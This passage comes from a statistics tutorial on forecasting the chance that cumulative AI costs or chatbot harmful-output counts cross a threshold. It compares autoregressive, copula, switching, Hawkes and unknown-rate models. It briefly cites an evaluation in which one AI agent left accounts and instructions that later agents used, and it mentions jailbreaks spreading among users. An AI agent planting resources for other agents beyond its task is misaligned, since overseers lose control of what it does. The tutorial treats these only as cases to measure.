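That could easily be chance, though it looks substantial. If the months are independent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.35 for eight months. With 24 months, an estimate between about −0.4 and 0.4 is compatible with independence. Showing that a true correlation of 0.1 differs from zero would take roughly 400 months of data. A forecaster who sets every statistically insignificant correlation to zero is therefore making a strong assumption.

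Lee's result can also be converted to an autocorrelation and compared with the others. If only the previous call matters, the lag-1 autocorrelation of a series of yes-or-no events is the chance of an event after another event minus the chance after a non-event, which is 0.227 here. If the correlation then fades as 0.227 to the power of the lag, the variance of the number of off-path calls in a long run is 1.227/0.773 = 1.59 times what it would be under independence, and the standard deviation is 26% larger. An effect that more than doubles the risk at the next step can therefore increase the spread of the total only modestly.

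### Totals over longer and longer blocks

We can see how quickly dependence fades by adding the increments in blocks of two months, three months and so on, and comparing the variances of the block totals. The correlation between neighbouring months doesn't show this. If the months are independent, the variance of a six-month total is six times that of a single month. Dividing the observed variance of the six-month totals by six times the single-month variance gives the term in brackets in the earlier formula for the variance of a total.

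In both columns of the table, neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.3. In the first column, the correlation between any two months is 0.3 to the power of the lag in months. In the second column, all months in the same year have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the firm signs a new contract each January that sets the level for the year.

| Months in block | Correlation fades | Same correlation all year |
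|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 1.76 | 4.30 |

The chance of exceeding the annual budget of 1,400 is 7.3% in the first case and 17.7% in the second, although a forecaster who looked only at neighbouring months couldn't distinguish the two cases.

The longest blocks matter most, but they are also the scarcest. Two years of data contain 12 separate two-month blocks but only two separate one-year blocks. Overlapping blocks use the data a little better, but they add little new information because they share most of their months. Several years of records, or records from many similar teams, help much more.

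### The variance-to-mean ratio

For counts such as harmful outputs, we can also divide the variance by the mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution and higher for an overdispersed one. If eight weeks have 2, 0, 1, 9, 8, 1, 0 and 3 harmful outputs, the mean is 3 and the squared deviations add up to 88. Dividing by 7 rather than 8, because the mean is estimated from the same data, gives a variance of 12.6 and a ratio of 4.2. Independent events at a constant rate would produce a ratio above 2 about one time in twenty, and a ratio of 4.2 or higher less than one time in a thousand.

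Before concluding that the outputs depended on one another, we should check exposure, which here is the number of queries served each week. Suppose the chatbot served three times as many queries in the fourth and fifth weeks as in each of the others. At a constant rate per query, we would expect 6 harmful outputs in each of those two weeks and 2 in each other week. For each week, we square the difference between the actual and expected counts, then divide by the expected count. The results add up to 7.67, and dividing by 7 gives 1.1. Adjusting for traffic removes almost all of the clustering, so the forecaster should predict traffic instead of looking for a change in the model.

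The ratio doesn't depend on the order of the weeks. It would be the same if the counts of 9 and 8 were a month apart, so it complements autocorrelation but can't replace it.

The ratio of the counts' variance to their mean also depends on how common the events are. If the underlying rate has a standard deviation of $c$ times its mean, and $\mu$ is the expected count, the ratio is $1 + \mu c^2$. With $c = 0.5$, it is 1.25 for a count that averages one a month and 26 for a count that averages 100. A rare harm can therefore look almost Poisson even if its rate often doubles or halves. If use of the product then grows a hundredfold, the same variation in the rate will cause most of the uncertainty in the forecast.

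When clusters arise independently, the variance-to-mean ratio of the total is at least the average cluster size. Affected runs in AISI's evaluation averaged 1.9 actions each. Even if those runs had been independent, the total for a similar set of runs would have a standard deviation of at least √(19 × 1.9), or about 6, compared with 4.4 if every action were independent.

### Resampling blocks of the record

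The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. The ordinary version draws single months at random, which destroys their order and repeats the mistake of marginal-only sampling. In 1989, Hans Künsch proposed drawing blocks of consecutive months instead. In 1994, Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano published a version with random block lengths, so that the joins between blocks don't fall at regular intervals.

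Twenty-four months of data contain 21 overlapping four-month blocks, starting in months 1 to 21. To build an artificial year, we draw three blocks with replacement and put them end to end. We repeat this 10,000 times and count how many of the years reach the budget. If next year's forecast average differs from the past average, we should instead draw blocks of past forecast errors and add them to the new monthly forecasts.

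The method doesn't require a formula for the dependence, but the block length is an assumption. Resampling preserves the dependence between months within a block but loses it where blocks join. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.8 and declines as months get further apart, so that the true chance of an overrun is 21.4%. If we treat the totals as normally distributed, four-month blocks would give an estimate of 13.7% and six-month blocks 17.0%, even with an unlimited record.

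Twelve-month blocks would preserve all the dependence within a year, but a record of 24 months contains only 13 of them. Eleven of the 13 include both month 12 and month 13, so nearly all the artificial years would combine parts of the same two recorded years. The bootstrap also can't produce a month more extreme than any in the record, so it gives poor estimates of the probability of crossings that require such a month.

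### How little 24 months can show

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would estimate the average as precisely as the correlated record does. It equals the number of observations divided by the bracket in the variance formula. For a long record whose correlation fades as $\rho$ to the power of the lag, it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

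With 24 months and $\rho = 0.8$, the effective sample size is 24 × 0.2/1.8, or 2.7. The exact formula, which allows for the short record, gives 3.3. A forecaster can therefore estimate the average from two years of data about as precisely as from three independent months.

If monthly spending has a standard deviation of 30, the estimated average has a standard error of about 17, compared with 6 if the months were independent. An error of 17 in the monthly average changes the forecast for the year by about 200, the entire gap between the expected total and the budget in the 12-month example.

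Splitting the months into weeks doesn't solve the problem. A monthly correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a weekly one of about 0.95, so the effective number of independent observations is still 104 × 0.05/1.95, or about 2.7. Weekly records do help to measure dependence that lasts only a few weeks.

The estimated autocorrelation also tends to be too low. When a persistent series stays above its true mean for most of a two-year record, the record's average is too high. Deviations from that average are smaller and change sign more often than deviations from the true mean. For the estimate described above, the bias is approximately $-(1+3\rho)/n$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and 24 months, the bias is −3.4/24, or −0.14, so the estimate averages about 0.66.

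Using 0.66 instead of 0.8 lowers the estimated chance of an overrun from 21% to 17%. The same effect lowers the estimated monthly standard deviation from 30 to about 25.5. With both errors, the estimated chance of an overrun falls to 13%.

We can correct the bias in the correlation by solving for $\rho$. An estimate of 0.66 becomes (0.66 + 1/24)/(1 − 3/24), or 0.80. But estimates from 24 months also scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the corrected figure is best read as the centre of a wide range. The formula can also give impossible correlations, since an estimate of 0.85 becomes 1.02.

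### Trends and sudden changes

A trend can look like autocorrelation. If spending rises from 10 to 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the deviations from the average of 35 are −25, −15, −5, 5, 15 and 25. The average product of neighbouring deviations is 175 and the average squared deviation is 292, so the estimated autocorrelation is 0.6, even though there is no random variation. A single step has a similar effect. Twelve months at exactly 80 followed by twelve at exactly 120 give an estimate of 0.91, although the record contains only one change.

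The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose spending is now 50 above its average. If this is a persistent deviation with a month-to-month correlation of 0.8, we would expect the excess to shrink to 50 × 0.8¹², or about 3, after a year. If it is part of a trend of 5 a month, spending will by then be 60 higher than it is now.

Removing a fitted straight line from a series can also remove real dependence between periods, because a persistent series can drift upward for two years by chance and appear to have a trend. If the true correlation between consecutive months is 0.8, removing a line from 24 months of data biases the estimate by about −0.22, so a typical estimate is 0.58.

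Records from outside the series, such as user numbers, price changes and new model versions, can help to distinguish the cases because they may show why spending rose. A known step belongs in the forecast averages, but the forecast should also include the chance of another step next year. If a vendor has changed its prices once in two years, future prices remain uncertain even after the forecaster removes that change from the record. Where the cause remains unclear, the forecaster can calculate and report the crossing probability under each explanation.

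### Estimating dependence with almost no data

With six months of records, or none, most of the information has to come from elsewhere, such as other teams in the firm. Comparing teams can also reveal shared causes that a single team's record can't. Suppose the spending of ten teams varies equally around their separate forecasts. If the teams were independent, the variance of their average would be one-tenth of a single team's variance. If it is four-tenths instead, the average correlation between two teams is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.33. This measures how much the teams' spending moves together in the same month. To measure how a team's spending in one month relates to its spending in the next, we can calculate each team's autocorrelation and average the results.

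A forecaster can then combine the firm's own short record with data from similar products. For example, six months of the firm's data might give an autocorrelation of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4, while similar products have averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting each figure by one over its squared uncertainty gives weights of 6.25 and 25, and a combined estimate of 0.52. The short record moves the estimate only slightly below 0.6 because it is the more uncertain of the two.

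If there are no comparable records, an analyst can still list the events that could affect many periods at once and estimate how likely each one is and how large its effect would be. For a bill, these might include a change of model, a price rise, a new cap on use or a company-wide launch of coding agents. For harmful outputs, they might include a new jailbreak or a faulty update. Such estimates are subjective, but leaving them out assumes that none of these events will happen.

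Finally, the forecaster should check whether uncertainty about dependence affects the decision. In the budget example, correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 between neighbouring months give overrun chances of 7%, 12% and 21%. A director who will accept a risk of at most 5% should act in all three cases, and doesn't need a better estimate of the correlation. If the limit is 10%, the decision depends on whether the correlation is nearer to 0.3 or 0.5, so it would be worth collecting more data from other teams.

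## Choosing a model of the dependence

The busy-year example showed that the monthly forecasts and the correlations between months don't determine the chance of exceeding a threshold, so a forecaster also needs a model of how the dependence arises. Five models cover most cases: an unknown rate, deviations that carry over from one period to the next, a copula, switching between normal and bad states, and events that trigger other events.

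### One unknown rate for the whole horizon

Suppose a company expects its chatbot to give 20 harmful outputs over the next 13 weeks and wants to know the chance of more than 40. If the outputs are independent and the company knows the rate exactly, the total follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20. The chance of more than 40 is then 0.0025%, or about 1 in 40,000.

For a new product, nobody knows the rate exactly. We can describe the uncertainty with a *gamma distribution*, which covers positive amounts and has a longer tail on the high side. Its *shape* $k$ controls how wide it is, because the standard deviation is the mean divided by $\sqrt{k}$. With a shape of 4, the standard deviation is half the mean. If $N_t$ is the number of harmful outputs in week $t$ and $R$ is the weekly rate, the model is

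$$R \sim \text{Gamma}(\text{mean } m,\ \text{shape } k), \qquad N_t \mid R \sim \text{Poisson}(R)$$

Here $m$ is 20/13, or 1.54. The count for one week follows the *negative binomial distribution*, whose variance is $m + m^2/k$, or 2.13. *A Semiparametric Discrete Hawkes Model with a Collapsed Gaussian-Process Prior* (Brisley, Ross and Paulin, 2026) uses this distribution for weekly disease cases and daily shootings because these counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

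The weekly forecast doesn't determine whether the rate lasts from one week to the next. The company could draw a new rate every week or draw one rate and keep it for the whole quarter. Each week's count would have the same distribution either way, but the distribution of the quarterly total would be very different.

A calculation with coin-like trials gives the chance for the quarter. A negative binomial count with shape $k$ and mean $M$ has the same distribution as the number of failures before the $k$th success, when each trial succeeds with probability $k/(k+M)$. If the rate stays the same all quarter, $k$ is 4 and $M$ is 20, so each trial succeeds with probability 4/24 = 1/6. More than 40 failures before the fourth success means that the first 44 trials contain at most 3 successes. The binomial distribution gives this chance:

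$$\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{44}{j}\left(\tfrac16\right)^j\left(\tfrac56\right)^{44-j} = \left(\tfrac56\right)^{44}(1 + 8.8 + 37.84 + 105.95) = 0.000328 \times 153.6 = 5.0\%$$

If the rate changes every week, the 13 weekly shapes add up to 52, and each trial succeeds with probability 52/72. More than 40 failures before the 52nd success means at most 51 successes in the first 92 trials, which has a 0.04% chance. A new model version halfway through the quarter would be an intermediate case, with two independent rates and a total shape of 8.

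| Harmful output rate | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of more than 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Known and constant | 4.5 | 0.0025% |
| New draw every week | 5.3 | 0.04% |
| New draw halfway through | 8.4 | 1.9% |
| One draw for the whole quarter | 11.0 | 5.0% |

Keeping the same rate every week makes crossing the threshold more than 100 times as likely as drawing a new one each week, because high and low weekly rates no longer cancel out. The correlation between any two weeks is only 0.28, but it is as strong between weeks 1 and 13 as between neighbouring weeks.

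This model suits a new product or a new model version with little history. Its result depends heavily on the shape, which often has to be estimated from similar products or by judgement. The chance of more than 40 harmful outputs is 0.5% if the standard deviation of the rate is a quarter of its mean, and 13.5% if the two are equal. The model assumes that a bad rate lasts until the horizon, so it fails if the company finds and fixes the cause of the harm after a few weeks.

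The same structure can also describe amounts, not only counts. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) studies long-tailed amounts that are independent once a shared unknown parameter is known. As in the earlier result for a bill with rare runaway months, the separate monthly forecasts nearly determine the chance of passing a very high limit, unless the parameter strongly influences the extremes.

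### Deviations that carry over

In an *autoregressive process*, a fixed share of each period's deviation from the forecast carries over to the next period:

$$x_t = m_t + d_t, \qquad d_t = \varphi\, d_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the forecast average for period $t$, $d_t$ is the deviation from it, $\varphi$ is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next period, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random change that doesn't depend on the past. If $\varphi$ is 0.8 and spending is 50 above forecast this month, we expect it to be 40 above forecast next month and 32 the month after, with the excess halving about every three months.

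To keep the monthly standard deviation at $\sigma$, the new change must have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$, which is 30 × 0.6 = 18 in the budget example. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\varphi^k$, the fading pattern that gave a 21.4% chance of an overrun.

That figure averages over all possible starting points, but a forecaster usually knows the latest bill. If December's spending was 50 above its forecast, the expected excess over the next twelve months is 50 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹²) = 186. This raises the expected total from 1,200 to 1,386. The standard deviation of the total given December's bill is 226.

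| December's spending | Chance of reaching 1,400 next year |
|---|---|
| 50 below forecast | 4% |
| On forecast | 19% |
| 50 above forecast | 48% |

The model suits spending that depends on habits and projects, which change gradually. Its simplest version produces normally distributed amounts, which fit skewed bills and small counts poorly. Tsoukalas and Kossieris (2019) solve this in *anySim package*, the manual for a simulation package in the programming language R. They first simulate a hidden normal series, then convert each value to a percentile and take the amount at that percentile of the distribution they want. Their examples include gamma and Poisson distributions, and a series in which 80% of the values are zero.

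The conversion changes the correlation, so the hidden series needs a different correlation from the final amounts. For a log-normal amount with a geometric standard deviation of 3, a hidden correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.69. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.3, as in the forecast of the monthly bill, it becomes 0.79, and the forecaster can ignore the difference.

A one-lag autoregressive process understates the risk if the correlation between months fades slowly. Many of Tsoukalas and Kossieris's examples use fractional Gaussian noise, in which it does fade slowly, with a *Hurst exponent* of 0.7. Neighbouring months then have a correlation of 0.32, and months a year apart have a correlation of 0.06. In a one-lag process with the same correlation between neighbouring months, the correlation after a year is about 0.000001. For the annual budget of 1,400, the chance of an overrun is 12.1%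 with fractional Gaussian noise and 7.7% with the one-lag process. An autoregressive process with more lags can reproduce the slow fading.

The model also treats permanent changes as temporary. After a price rise, it would predict that spending gradually returns to the old forecast, when the forecast should change.

### Copulas

A *copula* joins separate forecasts without changing any of them. Let $F_1(x_1)$ be the probability that the first period's amount is at most $x_1$, and define $F_2$ to $F_n$ in the same way for the other periods. These probabilities are percentiles, so each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The copula $C$ is their joint distribution, and

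$$P(X_1 \le x_1, \dots, X_n \le x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big)$$

In 1959, Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution has this form. *Sklar's theorem* lets us forecast the individual periods and model their dependence separately. This is useful when we already have good monthly forecasts, and Baron and colleagues use copulas with pretrained forecasting models for the same reason.

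The most common choice is the *Gaussian copula*, which takes its dependence from the normal distribution. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) describes it as arguably the most popular copula and notes its extensive use in finance and insurance. For two periods with percentiles $u$ and $v$, it is

$$C_\rho(u,v) = \Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(u),\, \Phi^{-1}(v);\, \rho\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile to a value of a standard normal distribution, and $\Phi_2$ is the joint distribution of two standard normal amounts with correlation $\rho$. To draw a path, we draw correlated normal values, convert them to percentiles, and look up each percentile in that month's forecast. Tsoukalas and Kossieris's method does exactly this, with correlations that come from an autoregressive process.

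The Gaussian copula rarely makes the most extreme months coincide. The *t copula* makes them coincide more often by dividing all the normal values on a path by the same random number. When that number is close to zero, all the values become extreme together. This happens more often when the *degrees of freedom* parameter, $\nu$, is low. As $\nu$ grows, the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

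*Tail dependence* measures how often extremes coincide. It is the chance that one amount is above a high percentile given that the other is above the same percentile, in the limit as the percentile approaches 100%. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives it as zero for the Gaussian copula (with a correlation below 1) and, for the t copula, as

$$2\,T_{\nu+1}\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

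where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\nu$ is 4, the square root is 1.29, and the tail dependence is 2 × 0.127, or about 0.25.

A tail dependence of zero doesn't mean that the amounts are independent, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out. The table shows the chance that one month is extreme given that the other is, with a correlation of 0.5 in both copulas:

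| An extreme month is one in | Gaussian copula | t copula with 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

If the months were independent, the chance in the first row would be 1%. The two copulas differ most in rare cases. Suppose a firm could absorb one month, but not two, with costs so high that any given month has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching them. The chance of two such months is about 1 in 18,000 under the Gaussian copula and about 1 in 3,800 under the t copula.

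The t copula produces shared extremes even when the correlation is zero, because the shared random number can make both amounts extreme. With 4 degrees of freedom, the tail dependence is then 0.08. The t copula also makes very low amounts coincide as often as very high ones. If only the high extremes have a shared cause, a copula with tail dependence only in the upper tail may fit better. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* gives the Hüsler–Reiss copula as one example.

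Cossette and colleagues use another family, Archimedean copulas, in which the dependence can come from one hidden variable that all the amounts share. The dependence is the same between every pair of months, so these copulas, like the model with one unknown rate, can't represent dependence that fades with time.

The main weakness of copulas is that a short record contains almost no information about how often extremes occur together. A 24-month record has 23 pairs of neighbouring months. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected number of pairs in which both months exceed their 1-in-100 level is 0.03 under the Gaussian copula and 0.07 under the t copula. Most records would contain no such pair under either copula, so the analyst has to choose between them by judging whether a plausible cause could make several months extreme at once.

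### Switching between normal and bad states

Some problems start suddenly and last until someone fixes them, such as a faulty model update or a jailbreak that works until the developer blocks it. A *switching model* represents this with a normal state and a bad state:

$$P(\text{bad tomorrow} \mid \text{normal today}) = a, \qquad P(\text{normal tomorrow} \mid \text{bad today}) = b$$

Suppose the daily chance of moving from the normal state to the bad state, $a$, is 1%, and the daily chance of moving back, $b$, is 10%. Normal periods then last 100 days on average, and bad periods last 10. In the long run the system must enter the bad state as often as it leaves it, so the share of bad days is $a/(a+b)$ = 1/11, or about 9%. Over 90 days we expect 8.2 bad days.

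If the days were independent, each with a 9% chance of being bad, the standard deviation of the number of bad days in 90 would be √(90 × 1/11 × 10/11) = 2.7. But the states persist, with an autocorrelation at lag $k$ of $(1-a-b)^k = 0.89^k$. The bracket in the variance formula is therefore 15.5, which raises the standard deviation to 10.8, more than the mean.

The number of bad days in a 90-day period is also far from normally distributed. The chance of no bad days is 37%, compared with 0.02% if the days were independent, and periods with at least one bad day have 13 on average. A normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation would not reproduce this pattern and would give a substantial probability to a negative number of bad days.

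For harmful outputs, we also need the rate in each state. If the chatbot averages 1 harmful output on a normal day and 11 on a bad day, and we expect 8.2 bad days in 90, the expected total is 90 + 10 × 8.2 = 172. The standard deviation of the total is 108, compared with 30 if bad days were independent. As with the autoregressive process, the forecast depends on the starting point. The expected number of bad days in the next 90 is 7.4 if we know today is normal and 15.5 if we know it is bad.

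Abraham and colleagues infer similar phases from incident databases. These phases may be easier to identify in a company's own records, because engineers often know when a faulty update went live and when they withdrew it.

Even with good records, the chance of entering the bad state is hard to estimate. A year of records contains only about three bad periods, so random variation in their number alone makes the estimate uncertain by more than half its value. The model also assumes that a bad period has the same 10% chance of ending each day, however long it has lasted. A team working on a fix probably makes progress, which would make very long bad periods less common than the model predicts. The next problem may also be much worse than any in the record, in which case the model would need more than two states.

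### Events that trigger other events

A harmful output can lead to more of them. For example, a user may post a successful jailbreak that others copy. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. The *Hawkes process*, introduced by the statistician Alan Hawkes in 1971, models such triggering. For weekly counts, Brisley and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda_t = \mu + \sum_{d \ge 1} \Phi(d)\, N_{t-d}$$

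Here $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of events in week $t$ given the past, and $\mu$ is the expected number per week that earlier events did not trigger. $\Phi(d)$ is the expected number that one event directly triggers $d$ weeks later. Summing $\Phi(d)$ over all delays $d$ gives the *branching ratio* $n$, the average number of events that each event directly triggers.

If $n$ is 0.5, an outside event triggers 0.5 events on average, these trigger another 0.25, and so on, so the cluster averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 events. *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) gives the general formula for this average as $1/(1-n)$. Ten outside events a quarter would therefore lead to 20 harmful outputs on average.

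*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) shows that the variance of the count over a long period is the mean divided by $(1-n)^2$. With $n$ at 0.5, this is 4 times the mean. Cluster sizes then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the average squared size is 2² + 4 = 8. Each cluster adds 8 to the variance of the count and 2 to its mean, which gives the ratio of 4. If every cluster contained exactly two events, the variance would be only twice the mean.

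We can apply this to the chatbot with 20 expected harmful outputs in 13 weeks. If clusters are short compared with the quarter, the chance of exactly $j$ outputs is

$$P(j) = \frac{10\,(10 + 0.5j)^{j-1}\,e^{-10-0.5j}}{j!}$$

Adding these chances for all $j$ above 40 gives 2.7%. This is about 1,000 times the chance for independent outputs at a known rate, but less than the 5.0% for one unknown rate.

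The variance formula also gives a quick estimate of the branching ratio:

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}$$

Hardiman and Bouchaud warn that this estimate is too low for short periods, because some of the triggered events fall in the next period. Suppose $n$ is 0.5 and each triggered event comes one week after the event that triggered it. The variance of the weekly counts is then 1.33 times the mean, so a forecaster who used only weekly counts would get 0.13 from the formula and miss most of the triggering. For 13-week totals, the ratio is 3.6 and the formula gives 0.47.

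Most applications require $n$ to be below 1 so that the rate settles at a long-run average. Hardiman and Bouchaud write that a process with a higher $n$ may explode in finite time. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that the expected number of events stays finite over any limited horizon if the effect of each event fades exponentially. A forecast with a fixed horizon therefore doesn't need this requirement, which can hide a dangerous period.

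Suppose one outside event arrives each week and the effect of an event lasts a week on average. Sornette's formula for the growth of the rate gives about 46 expected events over 13 weeks if the branching ratio $n$ is 0.8, and about 309 if it is 1.2. A jailbreak that spreads rapidly could have a branching ratio above 1 for several days. But the model doesn't limit the spread, so it would overstate the total once most interested users had seen the prompt or the developer had blocked it.

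The count can also keep rising after the triggering has weakened. Sornette estimates that in a 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, one group of hospital patients infected an average of 3.9 others each, but people who fell ill from 28 May onward infected fewer than one. New cases had not yet peaked by that date, so a forecaster who extended the rising case numbers would have predicted too many later infections.

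### Why short records rarely identify the model

Different models can produce exactly the same distribution. In the model with one unknown rate, the quarterly total is negative binomial, with a 5.0% chance of more than 40 harmful outputs. A model with independent clusters gives the same distribution if the quarter has an average of 4 × ln 6 = 7.2 clusters and their sizes follow a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 2.8. If each quarter has its own separate rate, quarterly totals alone can't show which model is correct, however many quarters are observed.

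The explanations can still lead to different forecasts for a longer horizon. If one unknown rate applies all year, the annual total has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 41. If independent clusters cause the variation, the standard deviation is only 22, because high and low quarters partly cancel out.

Triggering can also look like deviations that carry over, because the expected count in the weekly Hawkes equation depends on earlier counts, just as each deviation in an autoregressive process depends on earlier ones. *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process* (2015) uses this similarity to estimate a Hawkes process by fitting an autoregressive model to counts.

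The most serious confusion is between triggering and a changing rate. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated independent events whose rate changed from day to day, using daily rates taken from price changes in E-mini S&P 500 stock-index futures. The true branching ratio was zero, but the fitted Hawkes process gave values close to 1 for most years from 1998 to 2012. A standard check of the fit didn't detect the mistake.

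Much smaller changes had a similar effect. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated series, each with a branching ratio of 0.5, a 40% difference in the rate of outside events raised the estimated ratio to 0.9. They used these results to dispute a claim by Hardiman, Bouchaud and a colleague that the true branching ratio for this market is close to 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud defended the claim a year later, but acknowledged that it holds only if a Hawkes process represents the market exactly.

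A company could easily make the same mistake with harmful outputs. For the eight weekly counts in the earlier overdispersion example, the quick formula would give a branching ratio of 0.51, suggesting that earlier outputs had triggered about half of the total. Adjusting for traffic would lower the estimate to 0.05. Brisley and colleagues describe a similar problem with daily data, where a regular weekday pattern can look like events triggering others seven days later unless the model accounts for the pattern separately.

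The exact times of events can help distinguish triggering from outside causes, because only triggered events follow earlier ones at typical delays. In Sornette's simulations of bursts caused by outside events, a method that allowed for both explanations wrongly reported a branching ratio above 1 in fewer than 1% of cases, provided it had enough events and roughly correct assumptions about the delays. By his formula, a 50% chance of detecting a branching ratio above 1 requires about 56 triggering opportunities if the true ratio is 1.35, but about 2,000 if it is 1.05.

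Many records of harm are smaller than that. In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that simulated series of 30 events were often too short to distinguish a Hawkes process from independent events. The chatbot in our example produces only about 20 harmful outputs a quarter.

Utkarsh and colleagues studied pain reports from 39 patients with sickle cell disease. When they fitted each patient's series separately, a model of independent events fitted 28 of the 39 better than a model with triggering. When they combined each series with similar ones, the share with strong evidence for triggering rose from 15% to 74%. A company could combine records from several products in the same way, but only if the products behave alike.

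The result also shows that a good fit doesn't prove a cause. Utkarsh and colleagues estimated that the effect of one pain report lasted between 30 seconds and 6 minutes, although the patients were supposed to report once a day. Some of the apparent triggering may have come from patients making several entries in one sitting.

### Keeping two or three models

The record is rarely enough to identify one model, so a forecaster should calculate the crossing probability under two or three that fit it about equally well, each corresponding to a plausible cause. For the new chatbot, these could be a model with one unknown rate, which gives a 5.0% chance of more than 40 harmful outputs, and a triggering model, which gives 2.7%. If a faulty update is a realistic possibility, the forecaster should add a switching model.

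At least one model should have dependence that lasts until the horizon, even if the forecaster considers such dependence unlikely. With a weight of 10%, the unknown-rate model adds 0.5 percentage points to the averaged probability, which is 200 times the estimate from a known constant rate. Dropping the unknown-rate model because another fits slightly better would remove nearly all of the estimated risk.

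There is little reason to keep two models that give the same results for everything the decision depends on. In the budget example, an autoregressive process and uncertainty about the general level both gave a 21.4% chance of an overrun, so a director who needs only that figure can use either model.

Two models may give similar probabilities of crossing the threshold but imply different responses. If each harmful output triggers 0.5 others on average, preventing one that no other output triggered prevents two on average, counting itself. If the outputs are independent given an unknown rate, preventing one prevents only that one, and the company would do better to reduce the rate.

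A forecaster can also combine models when several causes operate at once. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) gives each patient individual parameters and lets seizures trigger further seizures. The same structure would suit a group of chatbots with different underlying rates whose users copy one another's prompts. The combined model needs more data than either model alone, so it works best with records from many products.

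| Cause of the dependence | Example | Model to try | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the general level | A new chatbot with no history | One unknown rate | The rate changes before the horizon |
| Conditions fade gradually | A project that keeps agent use high for months | Autoregressive process | A permanent change, or correlation that fades slowly |
| Several periods become extreme together | A supply shortage that raises token prices for months | t copula | Too few extremes to check the choice |
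| A problem starts suddenly and lasts until someone fixes it | A faulty update or an unpatched jailbreak | Switching between states | Too few bad periods to estimate how often they start |
| Events cause further events | Users who copy a successful jailbreak | Hawkes process | A changing rate looks like triggering |

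## Simulating whole paths

A formula can give the chance of crossing a threshold when a single cause links the periods. A real forecast may combine an uncertain level of spending, a possible price rise and a limit on use. There is rarely a formula for such a combination, but a simulation can handle it.

### The algorithm

1. Draw a value for each quantity that is uncertain but stays fixed until the horizon, such as the general level of spending. Keep it for the whole path.
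2. Draw the shared causes and their dates, such as whether a price rise happens and in which month.
3. Go through the periods in order. Draw each increment from its distribution, given the values already drawn and the earlier increments on the same path.
4. Adjust the increment for any response to the running total, such as a spending cap.
5. Add the increment to the running total. The first time the total reaches the threshold, record the period (the crossing time) and the amount by which the total passes it (the *overshoot*).
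6. At the horizon, record the final total.
7. Repeat for $N$ paths. The estimated probability is the number of paths that reached the threshold, divided by $N$.

The pseudocode below does this for an annual budget of 1,400, in thousands of dollars. The forecaster is unsure of the general level of monthly spending and thinks there is a 30% chance of a 20% price rise during the year.

```
crossings = 0
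repeat N times:
    level = normal(100, 15)            # once per path
    rise = random month from 1 to 12 (30% chance), otherwise 13
    total = 0
    crossing_time = none
    for month = 1 to 12:
        amount = max(0, normal(level, 30))
        if month >= rise: amount = 1.2 * amount
        amount = respond(amount, total)
        total = total + amount
        if crossing_time is none and total >= 1400:
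            crossing_time = month
            overshoot = total - 1400
            crossings = crossings + 1
    save total, crossing_time, overshoot
probability = crossings / N
```

Suppose that on one path the running total is 1,040 after nine months and the price rises by 20% in October. The last three months would have cost 110, 130 and 100 at the old price, but they now cost 132, 156 and 120. The total rises to 1,172, then 1,328, then 1,448, so the path crosses the threshold of 1,400 in December and exceeds it by 48. At the old price it would have ended at 1,380. The date of the price rise matters because an earlier rise affects more months of spending.

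If deviations carry over from month to month, the code also has to store the latest deviation and use it to draw the next one. Each path should then start from the deviation in the most recent bill.

### Drawing the level once per path

The most common coding error is to put the line that draws the level inside the monthly loop. Without the price rise or any responses, the level has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and monthly spending varies around it with a standard deviation of 30.

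If the code draws the level once, the variance of the total is (12 × 15)² + 12 × 30² = 43,200 and its standard deviation is 208. The budget is 200 above the expected total of 1,200, or 0.96 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching it is 16.8%. If the code draws a new level every month, the variance is only 12 × (15² + 30²) = 13,500.

| Treatment of the level | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of reaching 1,400 |
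|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 104 | 2.7% |
| Redrawn every month | 116 | 4.3% |
| Drawn once per path | 208 | 16.8% |

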